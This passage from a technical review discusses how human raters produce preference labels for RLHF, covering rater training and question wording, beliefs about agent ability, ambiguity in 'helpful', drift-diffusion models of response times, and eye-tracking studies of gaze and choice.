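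The mildest intervention changed only the question's wording. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" A group steered toward partial return saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a group steered toward regret saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows the share of choices each rule predicts correctly, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers steered toward that rule.

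| Change | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display the number beside each clip | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach the rule, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

When no one tried to influence them, people followed regret more than partial return in every experiment, which supports the earlier finding. This also left less room to move them further toward regret. Rewording the question moved people about ten points toward partial return but had no significant effect on regret. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to direct attention to expected outcomes. The wording had no significant effect of that kind but moved people significantly toward regret, so even careful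 designers can misjudge how raters will read a question.

The samples were small, with about 40 people in each group that saw the numbers and 9 or 10 in each of the others. The researchers also excluded many participants for failing comprehension or attention checks, including 33 of 60 in the wording experiment. In the first teaching experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

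Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see these changes as correcting the measurement of people's preferences rather than creating new ones, because they aim to change how people turn their values into choices without changing the values. Everyone in their experiment had learned the same rewards, so the researchers could do something that is rarely possible and compare the reward function they recovered from the choices with the true one. In most cases, reward functions recovered from the steered choices led to near-optimal driving more often than those recovered from the control group's choices. Teaching partial return in the original game was an exception. People followed the rule, but the recovered rewards were worse, which the researchers attribute to the limits of what partial return can reveal.

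Other details make it look more as if the training manufactured the preferences. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the partial-return group answered 4.2 out of 7 and the regret group 6.3. By then, the partial-return group was answering the question "which path has the highest score so far?", which requires arithmetic but no preference. This did no harm in a game whose scores came from the experimenters, but for text, nobody has the true reward function to check against. A developer who teaches raters that shorter answers are better will get labels that consistently favor short answers, and the labels won't show whether anyone likes short answers.

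### What the agent will do next

A rater may also treat the label as a lesson for the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted. Whether a lesson is good depends on the learner. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but terrible for a clumsy one.

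The regret formula assumes that the agent will act perfectly once the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that raters instead imagine how the agent in the clip would behave, so their version of the formula uses the behavior the rater expects. They tested the idea with videos from a driving simulator. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

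After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crashes favored cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.31, means that in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes was more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the person who had seen the safe car. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

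In written comments after the videos, people who had seen the crashes also described the car as less capable, so the videos probably changed their beliefs. But seeing a crash might make anyone more cautious for a while, whatever they think of the car's abilities, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Dandekar and colleagues also work out how much damage a wrong belief can do. Let δ be the error in the rater's estimate of how valuable one action is, compared with the belief that would lead to the best trained agent. Let γ, a number below 1, be the weight that each further step into the future receives. Then

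J(trained) ≥ J(best) − δ / (1 − γ),

where J is the total reward an agent can expect. If the error is 2 and γ is 0.9, the trained agent loses at most 20. At a γ of 0.99 the limit rises to 200, because the agent may have to live with a bad choice for longer. The proof assumes one-step clips, a rater who makes no random errors and an agent that obeys every label, so it is a guide to what matters more than a forecast.

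In simulations, whether it helped for raters to assume that an agent would move perfectly depended on how often it moved at random. When it did so half the time, raters who assumed perfect movement produced an average return of −8.45, and raters who knew about the randomness produced −7.36. With only 10 percent random moves, assuming perfection gave better results than the correct belief (3.11 against 1.47). Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limits or regularly showing them its current behavior.

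### What "helpful" means

The instructions for judging text are themselves ambiguous. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If a user writes that they have failed their driving test for the third time, one answer might explain the most common reasons for failing, another might offer sympathy and a third might set out a practice plan. Three raters could each choose a different answer even if they agree completely about which is the most informative, which the kindest and which the most practical.

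Psychologists who design tests distinguish the construct, the quality they want to measure, from the indicator, the question they use to measure it. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same construct in every group of people. When it doesn't (measurement non-invariance), an average across groups combines measurements of different constructs. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research, which has repeatedly found non-invariance between demographic and cultural groups.

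Consistency checks can't detect that a rater interprets "helpful" differently from the developer. Suppose a developer wants informative answers, and the more informative answer is also the more supportive one in 60 of 100 pairs. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean supportive, and makes no mistakes in applying that meaning, will pick the answer the developer wants 60 times. This rater will repeat all 100 choices if shown the same pairs a month later. A second rater understands the word as the developer does but makes random mistakes on 20 percent of pairs each time. That rater will pick the answer the developer wants about 80 times but repeat only about 68 choices. If the developer keeps only the more consistent rater, the labels will be less useful.

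Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing raters about what they think the criteria mean, and using differential item functioning, a method from educational testing that looks for questions on which people from different groups give different answers even though they otherwise score alike. If raters disagree because they want different things, a developer might train models that adapt to different users, but if they have merely read the question differently, the developer should rewrite it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons have a clear winner under any reading, and worry more about open-ended and value-laden requests.

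### Why raters disagree about answers

Some of the ambiguity comes from the prompt. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines pairs of answers on which raters disagreed, 100 chosen at random from each of two datasets. It sorts the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four broad classes: task underspecification, response style, refusals and errors.

Underspecification means the prompt allows several readings and the two answers follow different ones. The request for a goldfish poem is a mild case, since it leaves open whether the poem is for a child or an adult.

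Raters often disagree about style, such as how an answer should be formatted. These disagreements are closer to differences in taste, though a rater who likes lists may also believe that clear organization is part of being helpful. With refusals, one rater may be judging whether the request was safe to answer and another whether the user got what they asked for. When both answers refuse, raters also disagree about how they should do it.

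*Diverging Preferences* cites earlier work in which each rater's judgment of whether an answer was correct almost perfectly matched their judgment of its overall quality. Errors can still cause disagreement if only one rater notices a mistake, or if raters differ on how much it matters. In all four classes, the researchers inferred the causes by manually analyzing the examples, so each class is a plausible reason for a disagreement rather than a record of what a rater was thinking.

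The study also found that reward models based on the Bradley-Terry rule tended to score one answer much higher than the other, whether raters were unanimous or divided. In principle, a split vote should produce a small score gap. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that current practice trains reward models to predict the majority label. If only the majority choice enters the training data, a three-to-two vote looks the same as a five-to-zero vote.

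### When is a rating wrong?

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes treating disagreement as noise when it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or other mistakes, and as signal when the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience. The two can be hard to separate. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, attributes it to the material, the task and the raters, and notes that these sources interact. For example, people from different groups may read an ambiguous sentence in systematically different ways. Developers need to know what they are asking raters to judge before they can call one of those readings a mistake.

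*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters might play. In the extension model, raters apply the developers' views to cases the developers have no time to judge. In the evidence model, they help developers learn facts or what the public thinks. In the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it will affect.

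Suppose a user asks for a crude joke about a politician. One answer tells the joke and the other declines. Company policy is to decline, but seven of ten raters choose the joke. If the raters' job is to apply company policy, those seven are wrong, and the company can overrule or retrain them. If their job is to provide evidence of public taste, changing their votes to match the policy would falsify the data. The company should instead check whether the ten raters resemble the public.

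The raters might also be there to establish a fact, such as whether the joke repeats a false claim about the politician. Then the vote matters less than who knows the truth, since one rater who has looked up the claim may be right when nine who haven't are wrong. If the raters instead have authority, the company has a reason to follow the majority even when it thinks the majority is mistaken. A rating could still be wrong if the rater clicked the wrong button or relied on an idea of harm that no one could reasonably hold, but not merely because the rater disagreed with the company.

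The same distinction affects quality control. Developers often test raters on questions the developers have already answered, which makes sense if raters extend the developers' views. Agreement between raters is a useful check when they extend those views or provide factual evidence. According to Coyne, neither check suits raters who represent public opinion or exercise authority, because there is no reason to expect a diverse population to agree. InstructGPT's raters disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons, which could therefore be a defect or a finding, depending on their role.

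Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters by how often the raters agreed with them, with a soft cutoff of 75 percent. He reads Anthropic's early project as an example of evidence, because Anthropic let raters interpret the criteria and removed only a few whose work was very poor. His example of authority is "jury learning", a method from Gordon and colleagues (2022) in which a developer chooses which groups of people should decide a system's verdict and in what proportions.

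Real projects often mix the roles. Anthropic ran a chat channel where raters could discuss hard cases. Coyne thinks this diluted their independent judgment but may have been necessary. OpenAI told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but didn't make clear whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low, but he doesn't test this.

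His distinction also helps explain whether teaching raters a rule corrects their judgments or creates them. A company that wants raters to apply its policy to new cases should teach them the policy, and the training succeeds if their labels match it, but the same training would ruin a study of what the public prefers.

Coyne recommends splitting the rater's task into separate dimensions and choosing what role raters play in each. For example, a company could train raters in its own policy on legal advice, ask experts whether medical claims are true, and let a representative group decide how the model should handle political jokes. But Bradley-Terry training needs a single choice between two answers, so someone still has to decide how much each dimension counts.

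## How a choice forms over time, and what response times reveal

A rater who has settled on what "better" means still needs time to work out which answer is better. In simple choices, people usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so several research groups think developers should record the response time, measured from when the options appear to when the rater chooses.

### The drift-diffusion model

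Most of this work relies on the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 as part of a theory of memory. The model reduces a rater's thinking during a comparison to one running total of evidence. If a rater is comparing the two goldfish poems, a clever line in the couplets moves the total up and a forced rhyme moves it down.

The response time has two parts. During the non-decision time, the rater takes in the options without yet weighing them. The decision time follows, and after τ units of it the total is

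E(τ) = v·τ + noise(τ).

The drift v is the utility difference between A and B, so a positive drift tends to carry the total upward, toward A. The noise has a mean of zero and a variance that grows by 1 with each unit of time. The rater chooses A when the total reaches an upper boundary at +b, and B when it reaches a lower boundary at −b. More cautious raters have a larger b.

To find the chance of each choice, take any path that the total might follow to +b and flip it upside down, so that it reaches −b at the same moment. The drift makes the original path e^(2bv) times as likely as the flipped one, however long the path took. The odds of A over B are therefore e^(2bv), which gives

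P(A over B) = σ(2bv).

If we ignore response times, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 2bv. The flipped paths also show that a given rater judging a given pair takes just as long, on average, to choose the worse answer as to choose the better one.

The mean decision time follows from a similar argument. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. When the rater stops, the total is either +b or −b, so its average is b times the mean signed choice. The noise averages out to zero, so the average total is also the drift times the mean decision time. The mean signed choice is tanh(bv), and therefore

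mean decision time = (b/v) · tanh(bv), and mean signed choice / mean decision time = v/b.

(When v is zero, the mean decision time is b².)

If one rater has a drift v of 0.5 and a boundary b of 1, and another has a drift of 0.25 and a boundary of 2, both choose A with probability 0.73 because 2bv is 1 for each. But the first rater takes 0.92 time units on average and the second takes 3.70. Dividing the mean signed choice, 0.46, by these times gives v/b, which is 0.5 for the first rater and 0.125 for the second.

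The ratio exaggerates the difference between the raters because the second rater is also more cautious. We can correct this using their choices. Half the log-odds of choosing A is bv, which is 0.5 for both raters. Multiplying v/b by bv gives v², and taking the square root recovers the original drifts, 0.5 for the first rater and 0.25 for the second.

If a rater's drift, noise and boundary were all twice as large as another's, the two would make the same choices in the same times. By convention, analysts therefore set the noise to 1 for everyone, just as they set the scale to 1 in the Bradley-Terry model. Concluding that one rater cares twice as much as another assumes that both raters' evidence is equally noisy.

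The formulas also assume that the total starts at zero, midway between the boundaries. A rater who tends to favor the first answer on the screen would start closer to that answer's boundary. With a boundary of 1 and a starting point of 0.2, this rater picks the first answer 60 percent of the time when the two are equally good. If the first answer is better by a drift of 0.5, the rater picks it 81 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a rater who starts at zero. If a method assumes a start at zero, its estimate of the difference in utility will include part of the effect of this habit.

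### What time adds to a label

Response times add the most information when preferences are strong, as the table shows for a boundary of 1. Its last column comes from applying the large-sample error formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) to repeated choices between the same two answers.

| Drift | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time | Choices without times that are worth 100 choices with times |
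|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 118 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 682 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | about 18,600 |

Raising the drift from 0 to 0.5 changes the choices a lot but hardly changes the response time, while raising it from 2 to 4 halves the response time but barely changes the choices. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product it recommends. The skips all look alike, but a customer who hesitates before skipping probably came closer to buying.

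Knowing how strongly a rater prefers one answer can be useful even to a developer who only wants to know which of two answers is better. A few labels are enough to settle a comparison when the preference is strong, but Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that the strength of a preference can also help predict comparisons that nobody has made. If a rater strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C.

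### Tests on simulated raters

Li and colleagues studied a bandit problem in which a system has limited time to find a person's favorite option by asking them to compare pairs. For each pair, their method divides the mean signed choice by the mean decision time, then fits a linear regression to these ratios to estimate how much each feature of an option matters to the person.

In tests on synthetic data, a method that used only choices began to make more mistakes once preferences passed a certain strength, because nearly every answer was predictable. Asking about close pairs would help, but the system doesn't know in advance which pairs are close, and people take longer to judge them.

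Li and colleagues also fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets of human choices, then used the fitted models to simulate new choices and decision times. Adding decision times helped the system find the best option more reliably in all three datasets. Fitting the simulated participants to real data made them more realistic than invented ones, but they still followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, which favors a method that assumes it.

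Their method needs repeated choices on the same pair to calculate a mean time, and a pair in an RLHF dataset often has only one. Sawarni and colleagues instead train a network to predict the mean decision time of each pair. With a boundary of 1, the obvious loss to minimize is

L = ( Y − r·t )²,

where Y is the signed choice, r is the reward difference to be learned and t is the predicted mean time. The trouble is that any mistake in t goes straight into r. If the predicted time is 10 percent too high, the reward difference comes out about 9 percent too low. Their more robust loss is

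L = ( Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t )².

T is the time the rater actually took, and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, which can come from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. Suppose the true difference is 0.5, the predicted time is 10 percent too high and the first estimate is 10 percent too low. The two errors multiply, so minimizing the robust loss gives 0.495, which is 1 percent too low.

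Sawarni and colleagues tested this loss on Pick-a-Pic, a large public dataset of generated images. They used the dataset's images but simulated both the choices and the response times, using a drift-diffusion process driven by differences in scores from PickScore, an image-scoring network. The robust loss recovered PickScore's preferences more accurately than the simple loss or training on choices alone. This is good evidence that the mathematics works with large networks and realistic images, but it doesn't show how long people take to compare two pictures.

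### Tests on choices about food and money

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used real response times from an experiment in which 42 people chose between gambles that would each give them one of two foods at random. The researchers trained a small language model, GPT-2, on data from most of the participants. They then gave it a few choices by each remaining participant and had it predict that person's next choice without further training.

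With 16 examples, the model predicted 63.1 percent of choices correctly from earlier choices alone and 70.5 percent when it also had response times. With four examples, response times raised accuracy only from 58.1 to 60.5 percent. In a separate simulation, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of preference from 69.4 to 87.5 percent but lowered it on familiar kinds from 92.5 to 90.5 percent.

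Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a model can't adapt to unfamiliar preferences from choices alone, even with unlimited data. Their proof covers a simplified network with one attention layer. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could recover a person's preferences from enough of their varied choices, so the obstacle is in the network rather than the labels.

Their theory also averages, for each pair, the choices and response times of many people with identical tastes, whereas raters' tastes differ and their identities are often unknown. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, had already shown that response times give estimates that improve quickly under the drift-diffusion model. The 2026 paper by Echenique and colleagues extends this approach to anonymous raters who have different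 drifts but share an unknown boundary.

The newer method turns each label into an estimate of the drift. The estimate is a weight that depends on the decision time t, counted as positive if the choice was A and negative if it was B. For quick choices, the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, where b is the boundary. With a boundary of 1, the weight is 4 for a choice made after 0.2 time units, 1 after 0.5 units, 0.16 after 1 unit, and less than 0.01 after 2 units.

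A single weighted choice is a very poor estimate of one rater's drift, but it is right on average. The mean of many raters' weighted choices therefore approaches their average drift, even if each rater made only one. This could correct the error in pooled labels when a minority has much stronger preferences than the majority.

In theory, the error can be large. Echenique and colleagues cite a result by Gölz and colleagues that implies that, at a boundary of 2.5, no method using only choices can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the best possible average utility. Adding response times removes this limit if the model is correct and there is enough data.

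The improvement was smaller in their reanalysis of 13,793 choices that 98 people made between money now and more money later. The researchers summarized preferences as a direction, which shows how much a person cares about the amount relative to the delay. With 5,000 choices, the direction estimated using response times was about 3.6 degrees from the average of the participants' own preferences. Using choices alone, the error leveled off at about 6.5 degrees.

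### The test on raters of text

Kaufmann and colleagues make weaker assumptions about time. Their method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of response times, and only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater. If a rater takes 20 seconds over one pair and 90 seconds over another, training favors a larger reward gap for the first pair. A comparison that is alone in its group gets the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 percent as much data to match Bradley-Terry training.

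They then used MultiPref, a dataset of 227 crowdworkers' comparisons of answers to 5,323 prompts, with four judgments per pair. This is the only one of these studies that used response times from people rating a language model's outputs, and the times did not help. Training on them did worse than training on the raters' own statements of whether each preference was clear or slight.

Information about preference strength could still help. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked pairs by how much the four raters agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry training. Ranking pairs by the raters' own statements of strength raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414).

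Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rating form obscured the decision time. MultiPref's raters also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, stated how strong their preference was and justified it, all of which took time. The paper is also unclear about how the experiment grouped the comparisons, since the main text describes groups by rater and a figure caption describes groups by length. The result is therefore a warning about one dataset and does not prove that response times can never work for text. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend trying them again with a simpler form.

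### Why long answers are harder

Even with a simpler form, most of the response time would be reading time. Suppose a rater reads 240 words a minute and compares two answers of 300 words each, which takes 150 seconds of reading. If the decision then takes 5 seconds for a strong preference and 20 seconds for a weak one, the response times are 155 and 170 seconds. The fourfold difference in decision time becomes a difference of about 10 percent in response time, and the extra time spent reading one difficult sentence could hide it.

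Differences in length distort estimates of preference strength more. Two 50-word answers take 25 seconds to read, so the response time for a 5-second decision is 30 seconds. If raters choose A equally often in the short pair and the long one, dividing the mean signed choice by the mean response time makes their preference in the short pair look about five times as strong. A reward model trained on these times would learn that raters care more about differences between short answers.

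Li and colleagues found that leaving the non-decision time in made little difference to their results. But they assumed that each person's non-decision time was the same for every question, which is reasonable when someone glances at two snacks. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the properties of a text.

Echenique and colleagues offer a way to estimate non-decision time from response times and subtract it, but only if it is constant. For language model outputs, they suggest adding a feature to the drift to reflect the difficulty of longer answers. This seems unlikely to work as described, because an added term pushes the drift toward one answer, whereas difficult reading should bring it closer to zero whichever answer the drift favors.

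The robust loss helps when the estimate of the non-decision time is slightly wrong, because the error changes the reward roughly in proportion to its square. It helps little when the estimate is off by a minute and the decision took 5 seconds. ResponseRank can avoid the need for an exact reading time by comparing times only among pairs of similar length. But this doesn't account for differences in difficulty, such as between a simple 300-word story and a 300-word legal argument.

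Response times also include interruptions, so a rater who answers the phone during an easy comparison will appear to have found it very hard. Sawarni and colleagues suggest capping long times so that one pause can't dominate the training. In the anonymous-rater method, slow choices already have almost no weight, so a long pause mostly removes a label from the average.

That method is much more vulnerable to raters who click without reading. With a boundary of 1, a careless click after 0.2 time units counts about as much as 26 choices made after a full unit. The click also distorts the estimate of the boundary, which depends mainly on the fastest responses. Subtracting the reading time doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate of non-decision time also depends on the fastest responses.

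Honest raters may have different boundaries too. One may want to finish the batch, while another checks every claim. Echenique and colleagues prove that when boundaries differ, their estimate of the boundary converges to the lowest in the group. If the lowest is 1, most choices by a rater with a boundary of 2 come late enough to get almost no weight, so the most careful raters would have little effect on the result. Comparing each rater's times only with that rater's other times avoids this problem, though a rater's boundary can also fall as they tire.

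The hardest assumption to defend is that the drift stays constant throughout the comparison. Suppose answer A opens with a clear explanation and ends with a false claim, while B is plain but correct. The evidence favors A for most of the reading and then favors B. A hasty rater chooses A before reaching the last paragraph, and a cautious one reads on and chooses B. In the basic model, extra caution only slows the decision and makes the better answer more likely to win. Here it changes which answer tends to win, and a quick choice of A reflects incomplete reading more than strong preference.

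Echenique, Fallah and Jordan designed their 2025 framework to cover more general versions of the drift-diffusion model, but they tested it on choices about money and delay, which people can take in at a glance. Other versions of the model let the drift depend on which option the person is looking at. Li and colleagues suggest adding eye tracking to the model for crowdsourced work, where attention varies, to filter out unreliable responses. Eye tracking might also show whether the rater who quickly chose A had read as far as the false claim.

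## Where raters look before they choose

When a rater compares two pictures, their eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, then jump to another. Psychologists call each rest a fixation, and the total time a person spends looking at one option is its dwell time. An eye tracker records both, so researchers can see how a rater divided their attention between the options, which they can't learn from the label or the response time. But a long dwell time is hard to interpret, because the extra looking may have led the rater to choose that picture, or the rater may simply have kept looking at the picture they had already chosen.

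### The gaze cascade

In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference* (2003), Shimojo, Simion and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. At first, people looked at both faces about equally. Then their gaze shifted toward the face they were about to choose, which the researchers called the gaze cascade. The shift began about 0.6 seconds before the choice, according to *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments*. The shift was significantly weaker when people judged the shape of the faces instead.

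The researchers proposed a feedback loop to explain the cascade. People tend to look at things they like and to like things more after looking at them, so a slight preference for one face leads to a longer look, which strengthens the preference. This loop is the central claim of Simion's doctoral thesis, *Orienting and Preference* (2005). If this claim is right, a rater's preference for a picture comes partly from looking at it, and anything that draws the eye could change the label.

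### A model in which looking adds value

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, put a number on the effect of looking. Their attentional drift-diffusion model keeps the running total of evidence from the basic model, but the drift depends on where the person is looking. While the person looks at A, the drift toward A is

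d · (u_A − θ·u_B),

and while they look at B, it is

d · (θ·u_A − u_B).

Here u_A and u_B are the values of the two options, d is a rate constant, and θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the value of whichever option the person isn't looking at. Gaze makes no difference when θ = 1, and the person ignores the option they aren't looking at when θ = 0.

Suppose θ is 0.3 and both options are worth 3. While the person looks at A, the drift is 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 times d toward A, and while they look at B, it is 2.1 times d toward B. If they spend 60 percent of the viewing time on A, the mean drift is

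0.6 × 2.1 − 0.4 × 2.1 = 0.42

times d toward A. With the other settings that Krajbich and colleagues estimated, and treating this mean drift as constant, the person chooses A about 60 percent of the time, although the options are equally good. B would have to be worth about 3.7 to make the choice even.

The researchers tested the model on 39 Caltech students who had not eaten for three hours. The students rated 70 snacks on a scale from −10 to 10, then made 100 choices between pairs of snacks while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Afterwards they ate the snack they had picked in one randomly selected choice. The researchers fitted the model to the even-numbered choices and used it to predict the odd-numbered ones. A θ of 0.3 fitted the group best. When they fitted the model to each participant separately, θ averaged 0.52 and was below 1 for 35 of the 39.

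The model matched several patterns in the data. Students tended to choose the snack they had looked at last, unless it was much worse than the other. They also tended to choose the one they had looked at longer, even after accounting for the ratings. They looked at the left-hand snack first 74 percent of the time, and those who did so most often also chose it more often. The habit of reading left to right could affect a rater's labels in the same way.

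In this model, unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the choice depends on how good the options are as well as on the difference between them. If both are worth 6, the same 60 percent of viewing time gives A a 70 percent chance of being chosen. If both are worth −3, the person tends to reject the option they looked at longer. A rater who lingers over the worse parts of a bad answer might behave like that, but Krajbich and colleagues left disliked snacks out of the choices, so they didn't test this prediction.

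### Does looking cause choosing?

The best evidence that looking affects choice comes from experiments that control people's gaze. In a second series of experiments, Shimojo and colleagues controlled how long people looked at each face. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* reports that when participants had to turn their eyes toward one face more often, preference shifted toward it by about 10 percent. According to Caltech, the effect also held for abstract shapes. But showing one face for longer without eye movements made no difference, which counts against a theory that relies on people coming to like whatever they see more of. Krajbich and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Armel, Beaumel and Rangel that also changed choices by controlling viewing time.

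Pärnamets and colleagues (2015) let people look wherever they liked, but used their gaze to determine when to ask for a choice. *The gaze bias effect in toddlers* cites this as evidence that researchers can change a choice by manipulating gaze without the person noticing. This method provides weaker evidence than assigning viewing times. If people tend to look at the option they currently favor, asking them to decide while they look at A will produce more choices of A, even if looking doesn't affect preference.

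*Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that activity in one frontal brain region tracked accumulated evidence and that gaze amplified this signal, which is what the attentional model would predict.

Other studies found the cascade in tasks where the feedback loop doesn't predict it. Shimojo and colleagues had argued that it was special to liking, but *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* recounts that some later studies also found it in perceptual judgments. It even appeared when participants had to pick the item they did not want. In that task, they looked longest at the item they were about to reject, and looking at it probably wasn't making them like it.

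One alternative is that people examine whatever matters most to the decision. *Gaze Bias in Preference Judgments by Younger and Older Adults* attributes this explanation, called selective encoding, to Glaholt and Reingold. *The Tell-Tale Look* likewise discusses research suggesting that gaze shows what people will choose rather than what they like. For example, a rater might enjoy a crude joke but pick the polite refusal because company policy requires it. If gaze follows the choice, an eye tracker would record the rater looking more at the refusal.

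Value may also guide gaze before the decision. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* models looking as a way to gather information, and calculates that the most useful options to look at are those that seem good but whose value is still uncertain. Krajbich and colleagues tried a model in which looking had no effect on preference and people looked longer at the option that was ahead. It reproduced the link between dwell time and choice only by predicting too many fixations. They still cautioned that their data could not establish that looking caused the choices.

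*Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* (2026) runs two new tests on the snack data. If looking multiplies an option's value, the last snack a person looks at should have a bigger advantage when both snacks are appealing. The data showed no such increase. The attentional model also predicts an unusually large difference in dwell time when people choose the snack they had rated lower, because extra looking had to outweigh the rating. The difference was about the same as for other choices, in the original data and in six other food-choice datasets.

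The paper then considers an account in which gaze has no effect on the decision at all. The person decides, their eyes go to the chosen snack, and their finger presses the key a moment later. In each trial the eyes make one sudden jump, but the delay before the key press varies. Averaged over many trials, the jumps look like a gradual shift. The researchers fitted this account to the choices and response times alone, and it still predicted a gaze cascade. It also fits the finding that people looked at the chosen snack even more in the 200 milliseconds after the key press than in the 200 milliseconds before it. (The screen highlighted the chosen snack after the key press, which might have drawn some looks, but 200 milliseconds leaves the eyes little time to react.)

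This account doesn't explain everything either. Dwell time predicted choice more strongly in the data than in the model. In trials with only two or three looks, a longer first look also made people more likely to choose that snack, which a jump after the decision can't explain. Combining the two accounts still left some patterns unexplained. The researchers conclude that gaze before the key press probably reflects both the process of deciding and the decision once made. For a developer, a look early in a comparison may be part of how the preference formed, but a look in the last second is weak evidence of how it formed.

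### Eye tracking with generated images

Most of this research used faces or food. *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) studied the kind of comparison that developers use to train image generators. Thirty people each judged 60 pairs of generated images, making 1,800 choices in all. Each screen showed a text prompt and two images side by side. The researchers gave no criteria or time limit. Participants chose with an arrow key, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers selected images without obvious defects, so the differences were mostly subtle. A choice took 11 seconds on average.

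Participants divided their gaze about evenly between the images until roughly one second before the key press. Their gaze then shifted toward the image they were about to choose, which held about 80 percent of it at the key press. The shift was similar across confidence levels, peaking at 78 percent for low-confidence choices and 82 to 84 percent for the others, with no statistically reliable difference.

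The researchers also tried to predict which image a person chose, using logistic regression on 23 measures of gaze. They tested the predictions on people whose data they had not used to fit the model. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Gaze information | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Location of the first fixation | About 50% |
| All measures except the last fixation's location | 67.6% |
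| All measures | 75.1% |
| Location of the last fixation alone | 76% |

Knowing where someone looked last was therefore as useful as knowing all 23 measures. We would expect this if people look at an image because they have just decided to choose it, but then the last look tells us very little about how they decided. A developer who already has the label gains almost nothing from a second, less accurate record of the same choice.

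The 67.6 percent figure seems more interesting, because Papadopoulos and colleagues take it to show that people look more at the image they will choose throughout the comparison. On average, people looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13. They also fixated on the chosen image more often (10.7 times against 9.7) and returned to it more often (3.3 times against 2.9).

Most participants looked longer at the images they chose, but only slightly. The chosen image got 52 percent of the viewing time for the two images. Cohen's d is still large, at 0.99, because it compares the average dwell difference with how much that difference varied between participants. In the attentional model, with the values and θ of the earlier example, a 52 percent share of viewing would raise the chance of choosing A from 50 percent to only about 52.

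The final second could account for all of this difference. If a participant looks only at the images during that second, and the share of gaze on the chosen image rises steadily from 50 to 80 percent, the chosen image gets 0.65 seconds and the other gets 0.35. That 0.30-second gap is larger than the 0.17-second gap for the whole trial. Leaving out the location of the last fixation doesn't remove this second, which still counts toward dwell time and the number of fixations. The result therefore doesn't show that people looked more at the chosen image before then. To test that, the researchers could delete the last second of each recording and see how well the rest predicts the choice.

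Gaze was more useful for estimating confidence. People switched their gaze between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low, 0.34 times when it was medium and 0.31 times when it was high. The number of switches separated high-confidence choices from the rest with 66.1 percent accuracy, compared with 58.1 percent for response time and 55 percent for always guessing "not high." Using all the gaze measures together gave 62.4 percent, worse than the number of switches alone.

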